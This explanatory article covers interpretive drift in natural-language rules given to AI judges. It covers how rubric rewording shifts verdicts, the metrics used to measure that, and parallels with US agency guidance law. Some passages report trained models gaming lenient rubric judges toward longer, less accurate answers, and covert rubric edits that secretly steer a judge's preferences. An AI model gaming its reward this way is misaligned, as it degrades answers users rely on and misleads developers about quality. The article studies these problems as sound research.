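# Interpretive drift when rules are written in natural language for automated adjudicators

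## How written rules guide automated judges, and how agencies use guidance

Interpretive drift is a change in how a written rule works in practice that nobody openly adopted as a change of policy. It has long occurred in government, because officials apply statutes and regulations using memos and manuals that their agency can rewrite fairly easily. It now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers, online platforms and some public bodies give language models rules in ordinary English and let the models decide which answers, posts or applications satisfy them.

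A small rewording of a rule can change the verdict. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude, and revised some of them so that readers would agree more often on which responses complied. Under one original rule, a response "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty; under the revised version, it "must not promote or condone" them. Suppose a student asks how the rack worked, and a chatbot describes it accurately without moral comment. A strict reader would fail that answer under the first wording, because it opposes nothing, but pass it under the second. Yet most of the seven people the researchers asked to compare the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning.

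### What an AI judge does with a rule

An AI judge is a language model that applies a rubric or rule to a case and returns a score, label or preference. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what a grader should reward or penalise. The judge receives the rule, the question, the answer and an instruction in one block of text. He and colleagues asked their judges whether the answer complied with the rule, and told them to reply yes or no with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and no explanation, so the verdicts did not show how the judges had interpreted the rule.

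The judge's output has different uses. A developer comparing two models may average the judge's scores and publish the result. A platform can supply its content policy as the rule and a user's post as the case, then remove the post if the judge labels it a violation. An office can sort applications the same way.

Verdicts have the widest effect when developers use them for training. The judge often sees two answers to the same question and picks the one that better fits the rubric. Each pick is called a preference label, and developers train other models on large collections of these labels. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle drawn at random from a list. Developers then use the resulting preferences in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any ambiguity in the principle passes directly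 into the training signal, as He and colleagues point out.

### From a line in a rubric to a trained habit

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published both a rubric and the training procedure that uses it. One rule in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is "Responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question." During training, the model, K2, writes several answers to a prompt. K2 also judges the answers by comparing them in pairs against the rubrics and ranking them. The ranking determines the reward, and the training update makes answers with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable.

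If two answers are identical except that one opens with "Good question!", a critic that follows the rule ranks the plain one higher. Over many prompts, the model should lose the habit of opening with praise. Its users never see the rule, and nobody needs to repeat it in the model's instructions, because the model has learned the preference.

Even in this simple case, the critic may not apply the rules consistently. K2's developers let it weigh rubrics against its "internal priors", although they can mark some rubrics as mandatory. They also keep updating the critic during training, so the standards it applies can change even when the wording doesn't. They say K2 may well overstate its certainty, partly because the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, but they did not measure this. The report prints two prescriptive rules, one about opening compliments and one about sentences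 that explain why the response is good, and neither mentions hedging. Either the rules in use went beyond the printed ones, or the developers understood the printed rules to cover more than they state.

Other developers use rubrics that work more like a marked exam. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend criteria that a grader can check one at a time, with weights for importance and some negative criteria, or "pitfalls", for common errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns the judge's verdicts into a reward:

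$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones, and the total lies between 0 and 1.

A medical rubric might have three criteria. Giving the correct dose is worth 5 points, naming the main side effect and explaining when to see a doctor is worth 3, and advising the patient to stop other medicines has a weight of −2. Suppose an answer gives the correct dose and names the side effect, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor. It also doesn't advise stopping other medicines. A strict judge gives no credit for the second criterion and awards (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A lenient judge gives full credit for meeting half of it and awards 1.0, so adding the missing advice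 would not raise the model's score.

This kind of leniency was the most common error that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They trained models on medical and science questions. Within each field, the runs used the same rubrics and starting model and differed only in which AI judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models checked the results. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in the medical run and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel is a better reference than either judge, though it also consists of AI models and can be wrong. Even so, the comparison shows that changing the judge changed the training.

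Using a better judge does not correct an unbalanced rubric. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. The researchers did not rerun the training with different weights, so the link between the rubric's balance and those faults is only a correlation.

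### Interpretive drift and its four channels

A rule's practical effect can drift in four ways. The most visible is an edit to the text, as with the rule on torture. The editor may intend only to clarify the rule, and a reviewer comparing the two versions may agree that the new one is clearer.

Someone with authority over the people who apply a rule can tell them to read it differently without changing its text. Agencies do this with memos and staff manuals. The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is an extra paragraph in its prompt. He et al. added paragraphs telling the judge to read the rule narrowly or broadly, and verdicts changed on cases where the rule and the answer stayed the same.

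Sometimes a rule's author leaves a term undefined, and the reader has to decide what it means. "Minimize harm" is an example from He and colleagues. A model could count only physical injury as harm, or include damage to feelings and reputation, and it could switch between the two from one case to the next. The author might never learn which reading the model used.

Finally, drift can occur when an organisation replaces one judge with another that interprets the rule differently, but treats the rule as unchanged. This can happen when a company moves its grading to a cheaper model or a vendor retires the old version. Two judges disagreeing on the same day is not in itself drift. Nor is an open change to the rule, such as a developer announcing that neutral descriptions of torture will be accepted from Monday.

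None of these channels requires bad intent. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. Nobody at the company had chosen to promote goblins, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and during training the habit spread to answers written without the personality. A later model, GPT-5.5, was already in training before staff found the cause. OpenAI does not state whether an AI judge with a written rubric produced the reward, so the episode is firmer evidence about rewards in general than about rubrics.

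In covert preference steering, someone deliberately changes what a grader rewards in a way that those affected cannot see. The evidence that this could work comes from experiments in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026). In these experiments, rubric edits that passed a standard validation check still shifted a judge's preferences on other material, as well as the preferences of models trained on the judge's labels. To an outsider, such an edit can look the same as an honest clarification that had an unintended effect.

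### Guidance in US administrative law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how United States federal agencies make rules and how courts review agency actions. Legislative rules, which have the force of law, are the APA's most demanding category in everyday use. To adopt one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take written comments from the public and explain its final choice, a process called notice and comment.

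The statute requires only a brief notice, a chance to submit views and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. But Congress, the White House and the courts have added requirements over the decades, and a single rule can take many years. Franklin (2010), in *Legislative Rules, Nonlegislative Rules, and the Perils of the Short Cut*, lists reviews of the effects on small businesses and the environment, cost-benefit analysis of major rules, and a duty to respond to important comments.

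Agency guidance covers interpretive rules, which state how an agency reads a statute or regulation, and policy statements, which announce how it plans to use its discretion. The APA exempts both from notice and comment because neither has the force of law. Any duty on the public has to come from the underlying statute or regulation. When an agency applies a policy statement to someone, it must defend the policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued", according to a court quoted in a 2016 Congressional Research Service report on such statements.

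Practical needs also support the exemption. Statutes leave questions open, regulations leave smaller ones, and staff need answers before the next application arrives. Strauss (2019), in *Domesticating Guidance*, recalls measuring the result in 1992, when the Federal Aviation Administration's rules took up two inches of shelf space and its technical guidance more than forty feet. If all guidance needed public comment, agencies might write less down, and the public would then know less about how officials decide.

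Guidance without legal force can still determine how agency staff decide cases. Strauss describes it as an agency's "internal law". Managers use it to keep decisions consistent across hundreds of employees, and an employee who departs from it may face discipline. If a company has followed the guidance, staff will not accuse it of breaking the rule. The APA also lets an agency rely on guidance against a member of the public if the agency has indexed and published it or the person actually knew of it. An applicant may argue that the regulation means something else, but the examiner has little freedom to agree.

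That gap between legal and practical force leads critics to suspect that agencies use guidance to change policy without rulemaking. A congressional committee made that charge in 2000. However, Franklin cites a study that found little strategic use of guidance to avoid rulemaking, and Strauss thinks later empirical work has refuted the accusation of bad faith. Even so, a manual written in good faith to clarify a regulation can cause drift by changing who gets a permit.

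People who object to guidance can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully. They often argue that the guidance is really a legislative rule and so needed notice and comment. Courts have struggled with this question, with some looking for formal legal consequences and others asking whether the document is binding in practice. Strauss objects that the practical test confuses instructions that bind staff, which he thinks desirable, with instructions that bind the public. He would prefer that courts ask only whether the agency held notice and comment and, if it did not, deny the document the force of law.

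Franklin calls this the "short cut" and opposes it. It works for a company that the agency later tries to punish, because the company can then contest the agency's reading. It is much less helpful to the people a regulation protects. If an agency issues guidance instructing inspectors to overlook a type of pollution, the neighbours may have no enforcement case in which to object.

Timing and standing further limit court challenges to guidance. Courts often decline to hear a challenge to a policy statement until the agency has applied it. The challenger also needs standing, the right to bring the case, which in federal court requires a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and a ruling could remedy. An applicant whom an examiner turned down because of a manual can usually show such an injury, but someone who merely thinks the manual misstates the law usually cannot.

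## What rewording a rubric does to an AI judge's verdicts

Researchers test how much a rubric's wording matters by having a judge grade the same cases twice, changing only the text of the rule in between. A flip is a case whose verdict changes when the rubric or the judge changes but the case stays the same. If the rewrite keeps the rule's meaning, every flip counts against the judge. When the rewrite makes the rule stricter or reverses it, the rule's author wants flips, and too few suggest that the judge isn't following the text.

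The raw count of flips needs a correction, because many judges contradict themselves when they receive exactly the same prompt twice. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract this repeat noise:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

Here $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that differ between the original rule and the rewrite, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that differ between identical runs. The correction can change which judge looks worst. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts under each kind of rewrite, but 6.8% also differed between identical runs, so only about 1% was attributable to the wording.

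### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Weng and colleagues gave each judge a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the conduct was safe or unsafe. They then rewrote the policy by restructuring its sentences, swapping in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or gathering its exceptions into a section at the front. They used a rewrite only if three people all agreed that it kept the original's scope, force and exceptions, among other features.

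After the correction for noise, these rewrites changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts from three of the four small commercial models in the main test. Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge rated the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front. The second verdict seems better, but the policy's meaning doesn't explain the change.

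Negation causes a different kind of error, in which the judge reverses the rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote pairs of criteria with the same meaning for counselling conversations, in Korean and in English. One criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary. Its negated Korean version required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Given a conversation that ended with a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but gave this as its reason for marking the negated rule as violated.

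Across six low-cost models, Han and Kim found that the two wordings received different verdicts in 11–15% of such pairs. The pairs also included rules written once with a condition and once with an exception. Claude drafted all the criteria and no person reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs may not be perfectly equivalent. Han and Kim advise writing requirements affirmatively where possible, which takes little effort in any case.

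Changing only the numbers on a rubric's scale can affect a judge's verdicts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept every description in a rubric but reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that gave an answer 4 on the normal scale should now give it 2. The researchers converted the new scores back and compared them with a plain repeat of the original test. Agreement was lower after the reversal in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

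The type of verdict also affects how often rewording changes it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges two wordings of the same instruction, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". On such yes-or-no questions, agreement between the two wordings was 5.7 percentage points lower than agreement between repeats of the same wording. On ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, it was 18.1 points lower. When the researchers merged the five ratings into high and low, that gap shrank to 7.4 points. A finer scale gives a judge more neighboring ratings to switch between, and most of the changes were by a single point.

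Version numbers and similar notes are safer in a log than in the prompt, where they can change a judge's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version tags, audit dates and similar notes to the policy that the judge read, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts. Across the judges, most such changes were from safe to unsafe.

### Locking the rubric into a checklist

A judge that interprets the rubric afresh for every case could instead interpret it once and save the result. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on student essays and summaries that people had already scored, using three versions of each rubric. The original listed the score levels from highest to lowest. The reordered version kept every word but put the lowest level first. The paraphrase kept the order and changed the words.

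In the researchers' example, "The explanation is crystal clear and completely logical" becomes "The writing demonstrates distinct clarity and flawless reasoning." Even this mild paraphrase replaces "explanation" with "writing," which a marker might take to include grammar and style.

The team compared four scoring methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. In direct scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric, writes a short rationale and gives a score. AutoScore first picks out evidence, then scores only that evidence. Both methods lost much of their agreement with human markers under the reordered rubric, most visibly on the ASAP 2.0 set of argumentative essays. Agreement also fluctuated for a third method, which scores each trait separately, but barely changed for the locked method, RULERS. Hong and colleagues show these shifts in a chart and give no figures for them.

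RULERS begins by having a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, with 20 items in these tests. Software stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For each essay the judge rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and copies out supporting quotations. A program confirms that the quotations really occur in the essay and then computes a score for each trait:

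$$s = \text{round}\big(1 + (S-1)\,\mu\big)$$

$S$ is the top of the scale and $\mu$ is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a trait has five items, the judge rates them 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the scale runs from 1 to 6. The ratings add up to 8 out of a possible 10, so $\mu$ is 0.8 and the score is 5. If too few quotations pass the check, the program caps the score. A last step, fitted on a sample of human marks, adjusts the scores to match the spread of human scores.

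Reordering has little effect because the judge is given only the checklist, not the original list of levels. But the experiment measured agreement with human markers, not how often verdicts changed. A judge could agree with the markers equally well under two versions of a rubric while scoring different essays higher.

The same limit applies to the test that removed one component at a time. Without locking, agreement on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.728 to 0.699, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without the final adjustment to human marks, it fell to 0.264. Locking therefore added only a little accuracy, and its main benefit is probably consistency.

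Locking also still requires interpretation, but at an earlier stage, when the rubric is converted into a checklist. When Hong and colleagues converted the same summarisation rubric three times, they always got 20 items, but the number that called for a quotation from a single sentence varied widely, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2. A developer who converts the same rubric again next year could therefore end up with a different test. The researchers acknowledge that a lock may faithfully preserve a flawed specification.

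### Reversed criteria that leave the verdict unchanged

Interpreting a rule consistently is of little use if the judge doesn't follow it. To test whether a judge does, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, they had a language model rewrite a criterion to require the opposite, and left the conversation and the answer unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flipped its verdict on only 16.8% of answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA.

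Bagaria and colleagues argue that a judge sensitive to the criterion should flip its verdict whenever the criterion is reversed. That holds only if every answer must satisfy exactly one of the two versions. Suppose a criterion asks an answer to recommend seeing a doctor within a day, and the reversed version asks it to advise against that. An answer that never mentions timing fails both, so a careful judge would fail it both times. In the experiment, 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the LLaMA answers failed both times. An unknown share of those verdicts may have been correct, so the low flip rates may overstate how often the judge ignored the rule.

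A companion test mostly avoids this problem. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and had a model write two answers, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one only 37.7% of the time, and did the reverse 17.8% of the time. This judge was poor at matching answers to rules in general, so it is hard to tell whether it ignored the reversed criteria or failed to interpret them.

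The same paper's third piece of evidence is that classifiers given only the text of a criterion, without the answer, predicted the judge's verdicts with 80–88% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. Some of this is expected, since demanding criteria fail more often whoever grades them, but it would be worrying if negative phrasing lowered scores by itself.

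Newer judges do respond when rewording changes a policy's meaning. Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for instance by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and only one of the 516 flips went from safe to unsafe.

Judges can react to wording that should not matter, such as the position of an irrelevant exception, and fail to respond to changes that should, such as a reversed demand. Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that meaningful edits have a stronger effect than meaningless ones, because the weakest response to a lenient policy was about three times the strongest response to an equivalent rewrite. They nevertheless describe the two effects as comparable in strength. Even so, someone who sees only that a verdict has changed can't tell which kind of edit caused it.

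### Newer judges, larger judges and clearer rubrics

The reversal experiment and the comparison of locked and unlocked rubrics each used a small model from 2024. Judges have improved much since then. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check research reports against single criteria and compared the results with human labels. Llama-3.1-8B, which is close in size and age to the judge in the reversal test, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, barely better than chance. Qwen3.5-9B, which is about as small but much newer, reached 88.1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%.

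Rewording also has little effect on the verdicts of some of the strongest judges. Under Weng and colleagues' equivalent policies, GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts than it did on repeat runs, but it changed 59% of them when the policy became lenient. In Han and Kim's test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave different verdicts on 0–3.5% of the same-meaning pairs. It could reason at length before answering, while the cheaper models had reasoning switched off or set low, so the result doesn't show whether size or reasoning made the difference.

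Larger models are not reliably steadier judges. In the renumbering test by Kim and colleagues, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was less steady than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of five benchmarks. GPT-5.4's agreement barely fell on two benchmarks but dropped by 15.5 percentage points on one with a ten-point scale. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no consistent gain from size across three sizes of Qwen3.

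A judge's stability under one rubric doesn't carry over to another, so a developer has to test the judge and the rubric together. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under the first safety policy that Weng and colleagues used, but the least steady under a second.

A rubric can also leave less to interpret. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when judges graded exams with the official answers, small and cheap models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. The experiment did not vary the wording, so it supports the point only indirectly. But a criterion that gives the correct dose in milligrams leaves a judge far less to interpret than one that requires a clear explanation.

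### How equal agreement can hide hundreds of changed verdicts

Developers often approve a revised rubric by checking that the judge still agrees with human labels about as often as before. That check can miss a very large change. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 yes-or-no cases under two versions of a rubric and agrees with the human labels on 730 cases each time. It makes 270 errors under each version. Let $k$ be the number of cases it gets wrong under both. On those cases the two verdicts match, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The number of flips is therefore:

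$$D = 270 + 270 - 2k$$

If the two sets of errors fall on exactly the same cases, $k$ is 270 and no verdicts have flipped. If they don't overlap at all, the judge has changed 540 verdicts while its agreement stayed at 73%. If they were statistically independent, about 73 errors would overlap and about 394 verdicts would flip.

The flips can also go in opposite directions in different subjects. Say half the cases concern medicine and half law. Under the old rubric, the judge wrongly passes 270 medical answers and makes no other mistake. Under the new one, it wrongly passes 270 legal answers instead. Agreement and the total number of passes stay the same, but the judge is now much stricter on medical answers and much more lenient on legal ones.

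This is an extreme case, and researchers have measured far fewer flips, but they do occur. Weng and colleagues compared safety scores under original and rewritten policies. The rankings of cases correlated at 0.86 to 0.94, but 2.9–7.4% of cases still switched between pass and fail.

Anyone who revises a rubric should report how many verdicts flipped, broken down by direction and subject area, alongside the overall agreement. The counts come from a frozen case set, a fixed collection of cases that the judge grades again whenever the rubric or the judge changes. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes edits by Ding and colleagues that passed benchmark checks but still altered the models trained on the judge's labels. Overall agreement alone can miss edits like these.

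### Criteria drift in human graders

The arithmetic treats the human labels as fixed, but people change their standards too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this in a study of nine practitioners who were building automated graders. The participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs led them to revise the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen, so they could not have written a complete rubric in advance. The researchers called this criteria drift.

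A human grader might begin by rewarding short answers, then see several that omit a safety warning and decide to accept longer answers that include one. The early labels now reflect a standard the grader has abandoned, so an AI judge that disagrees with them may be applying the newer standard correctly. Better models don't solve this, because it is the human graders' standard that changes. Graders can limit the problem by reviewing their early cases once their criteria have settled, before anyone uses the labels to compare two versions of a rubric.

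## One rulebook, several AI readers

Two AI judges can each apply a rule consistently and still disagree about what it requires. He and colleagues measured this disagreement by giving five models the same rules and conversations. They then tried to reduce it in two ways borrowed from law, by telling the models how to interpret a rule and by rewriting the rule itself.

### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

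Their measure is Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. It is zero when all readers return the same verdict and highest when the verdicts split evenly. For a rule $c$ and a conversation $s$:

$$D_c(s) = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

$P(y)$ is the share of readers that return verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts, the score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose five models decide whether an answer respects a user's privacy. If all five pass it, the score is 0. If four pass it and one fails it, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.72. A three-to-two split scores 0.97. The score is not the percentage of models that disagree, since one dissenter among five raises it to nearly three-quarters of its maximum.

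The score does not depend on which verdict is more common. Five passes and five fails both score 0, so an edit that moved every model from pass to fail would leave the entropy unchanged.

### Five models, 56 rules and 5,000 conversations

The five readers were open models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama. He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They tried all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, then the five most divisive on all 5,000.

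For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. Two rules split the models in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The rule on torture and slavery split the models in only 24%.

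Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Under Anthropic's originals, a model chose the better of two answers, such as the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". Under the adapted versions, it decides whether a single answer meets an absolute requirement. If a chatbot supplies a spreadsheet formula that a user requested, one judge could fail the answer under the equality rule because nothing in it recognises a right, while another could pass it because nothing in it offends equality. The judges had to answer yes or no, with no option to say that the rule did not apply. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI methods don't check whether a rule is relevant, but they don't report how many splits arose this way. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that models disagree about equality itself.

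A developer who tested the equality rule only on Qwen would have missed the disagreement between models, which is why developers need to test more than one. When the researchers told a single Qwen model to read the rule in twelve different ways, its verdicts hardly varied, and the rule was one of the most stable of the 56 rules.

### Legal canons as prompts

American judges use canons of construction, rules of thumb for reading statutes. He et al. turned this practice into twelve reading strategies and added them, one at a time, to the AI judges' prompts. The "narrow" strategy keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, as textualist judges do, and the "broad" strategy follows the purpose behind them. The other ten come from canons in *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One of these, "negative implication", holds that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. If a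 rule forbids racist and sexist answers, an AI judge using this strategy should not extend the rule to jokes about old age.

Naming an interpretive strategy usually brought the models' judgments closer together. The researchers tested twelve strategies on each of five rules, and average entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, though sometimes only slightly. On the equality rule, negative implication cut entropy from 0.81 to 0.55, while the narrow strategy cut it only to 0.79. A few strategies increased entropy. For example, entropy on a rule that responses should "clearly prefer human control" rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when the prompt told the models not to extend the rule to cases it didn't cover.

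A strategy can also make models disagree where they had agreed. The researchers compared the average fall in entropy where the models had disagreed with the average rise where they had agreed. On the rule about humanity's benefit, the fall was larger than the rise for only one of the twelve strategies. This comparison is harsh because it gives the few conversations on which the models had agreed as much weight as the many on which they had not. Still, it shows that a developer should choose a strategy for each rule and test it.

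*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes an older objection to relying on canons at all, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He wrote that canons are themselves general rules and cannot "provide for their own interpretation". Two models told to follow a rule's purpose may still disagree about what that purpose is. Hart accepted that canons could reduce uncertainty, and the entropy results fit that claim.

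When not told how to read the rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading in cases where the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite verdicts. The lean varied by rule, and most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A developer who adds "read this rule narrowly" to a prompt may therefore be reversing the judge's default.

### Rewriting rules until the readings agree

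For the second remedy, He and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite rules. A larger Qwen model then judged conversations under each rewrite, once for each of the twelve strategies. The reward for a rewrite combined two scores:

$$r = 0.8\,(1-\bar{D}) + 0.2\,E$$

$\bar{D}$ is the average entropy across the twelve readings, and $E$ measures how closely the new text matches the old, character by character. The second term discourages wholesale rewriting but does not reliably preserve meaning, because adding "not" to a rule changes only a few characters and can reverse what it requires.

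The five revisions that the researchers selected all reduced disagreement sharply:

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
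| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be about 0.413 if one of the twelve readings dissented in every conversation, and about 0.033 if that happened in roughly one conversation in twelve. But all twelve readings came from one model, and the equality rule shows that a single model can agree with itself while other models disagree, so the fall from 0.413 to 0.033 is not evidence that five different models would agree on the new wording.

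Three of the five revisions replaced a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something, which probably explains much of the new agreement. For example, a bread recipe does nothing to "oppose" torture, so it fails the original rule under a strict reading and passes under a relaxed one. The recipe plainly doesn't "condone" torture, so it should pass the revised rule under any reading.

The two rules about humanity still require something positive, so it is less obvious what the readings agreed on. A bread recipe, for example, doesn't prioritise reducing global risks. Entropy is zero whether all twelve readings fail the recipe or all pass it, so the scores can't distinguish a rule that has become clear and sensible from one that fails nearly everything.

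### When clarification becomes amendment

A revision clarifies a rule if it selects a meaning that the original wording could reasonably bear. It amends the rule if it permits something that every reasonable reading of the original forbade, or forbids something that every such reading allowed. The revision to the torture rule could do both. Under the original wording, a neutral account of how the rack worked might fail because it doesn't explicitly object to torture, or pass because describing cruelty frankly is enough to oppose it. The revision resolves this ambiguity by allowing the neutral account, much as an agency's interpretive rule might.

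Suppose a user asks whether slavery was wrong and the chatbot replies only that people have held different views. That reply can hardly be read as opposing slavery, but a judge could conclude that it neither promotes nor condones slavery and pass it, so the edit has changed the rule for this case.

The paper mixes up the two versions in one passage, where it describes the revision as adding the duty to oppose. But its appendix lists "discourage and oppose" among the original rules and "not promote or condone" among the revisions.

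Other attempts to clarify the same rule would have produced different policies. One required the model to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, so the neutral answer about the rack would fail. Another prohibited even "describing" torture, so the answer would fail even if it condemned the practice.

He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the versions and score each rewrite 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The version requiring explicit condemnation averaged 1.00, the selected version 0.43 and the ban on describing torture 0.00. An average of 0.43 could come from five scores of 1 and two of −1. The other two revisions that turned a positive duty into a prohibition averaged 0.71 and 0.67, while the two about humanity averaged 1.00. These scores suggest that people noticed when a duty became a prohibition, but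 seven is too small a group to be sure.

A majority still approved all five selected revisions, but the annotators compared sentences without seeing how each version would decide cases. Someone might accept "not condone" as a fair paraphrase of "oppose" until they saw that it let the evasive answer about slavery pass.

Human review did catch worse failures when the researchers prompted a model to revise rules without training it. The annotators approved only one of the five results. One revision turned a rule about minimising long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This reduces disagreement because judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but it does nothing to protect humanity.

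Testing a fixed set of cases before and after each edit would give reviewers better evidence. If the readings split on a case before the edit and agree afterwards, the edit has settled an open question. If they all agreed before and all give the opposite verdict afterwards, the edit has almost certainly changed the rule. Average entropy combines these outcomes, so a developer would need to count them separately. Settling an open question is also a policy choice, because someone has to decide which reading applies.

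### Three judges and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI judges can also disagree when given a complete rulebook. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and had them assess 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

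Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, with an average of 72.3%. That sounds respectable, but judges who flagged responses at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for groups of raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The three judges flagged 40% of responses on average and passed 60%. Two judges deciding at random at those rates would both flag 16% of responses and both pass 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.723 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which matches the figure Zhang and colleagues report. On this scale 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, and researchers conventionally call 0.42 moderate.

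In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 passed it because it found no false statements, while Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The Model Spec asks for factual accuracy, but the judges disagreed about whether a deliberate omission violates that standard.

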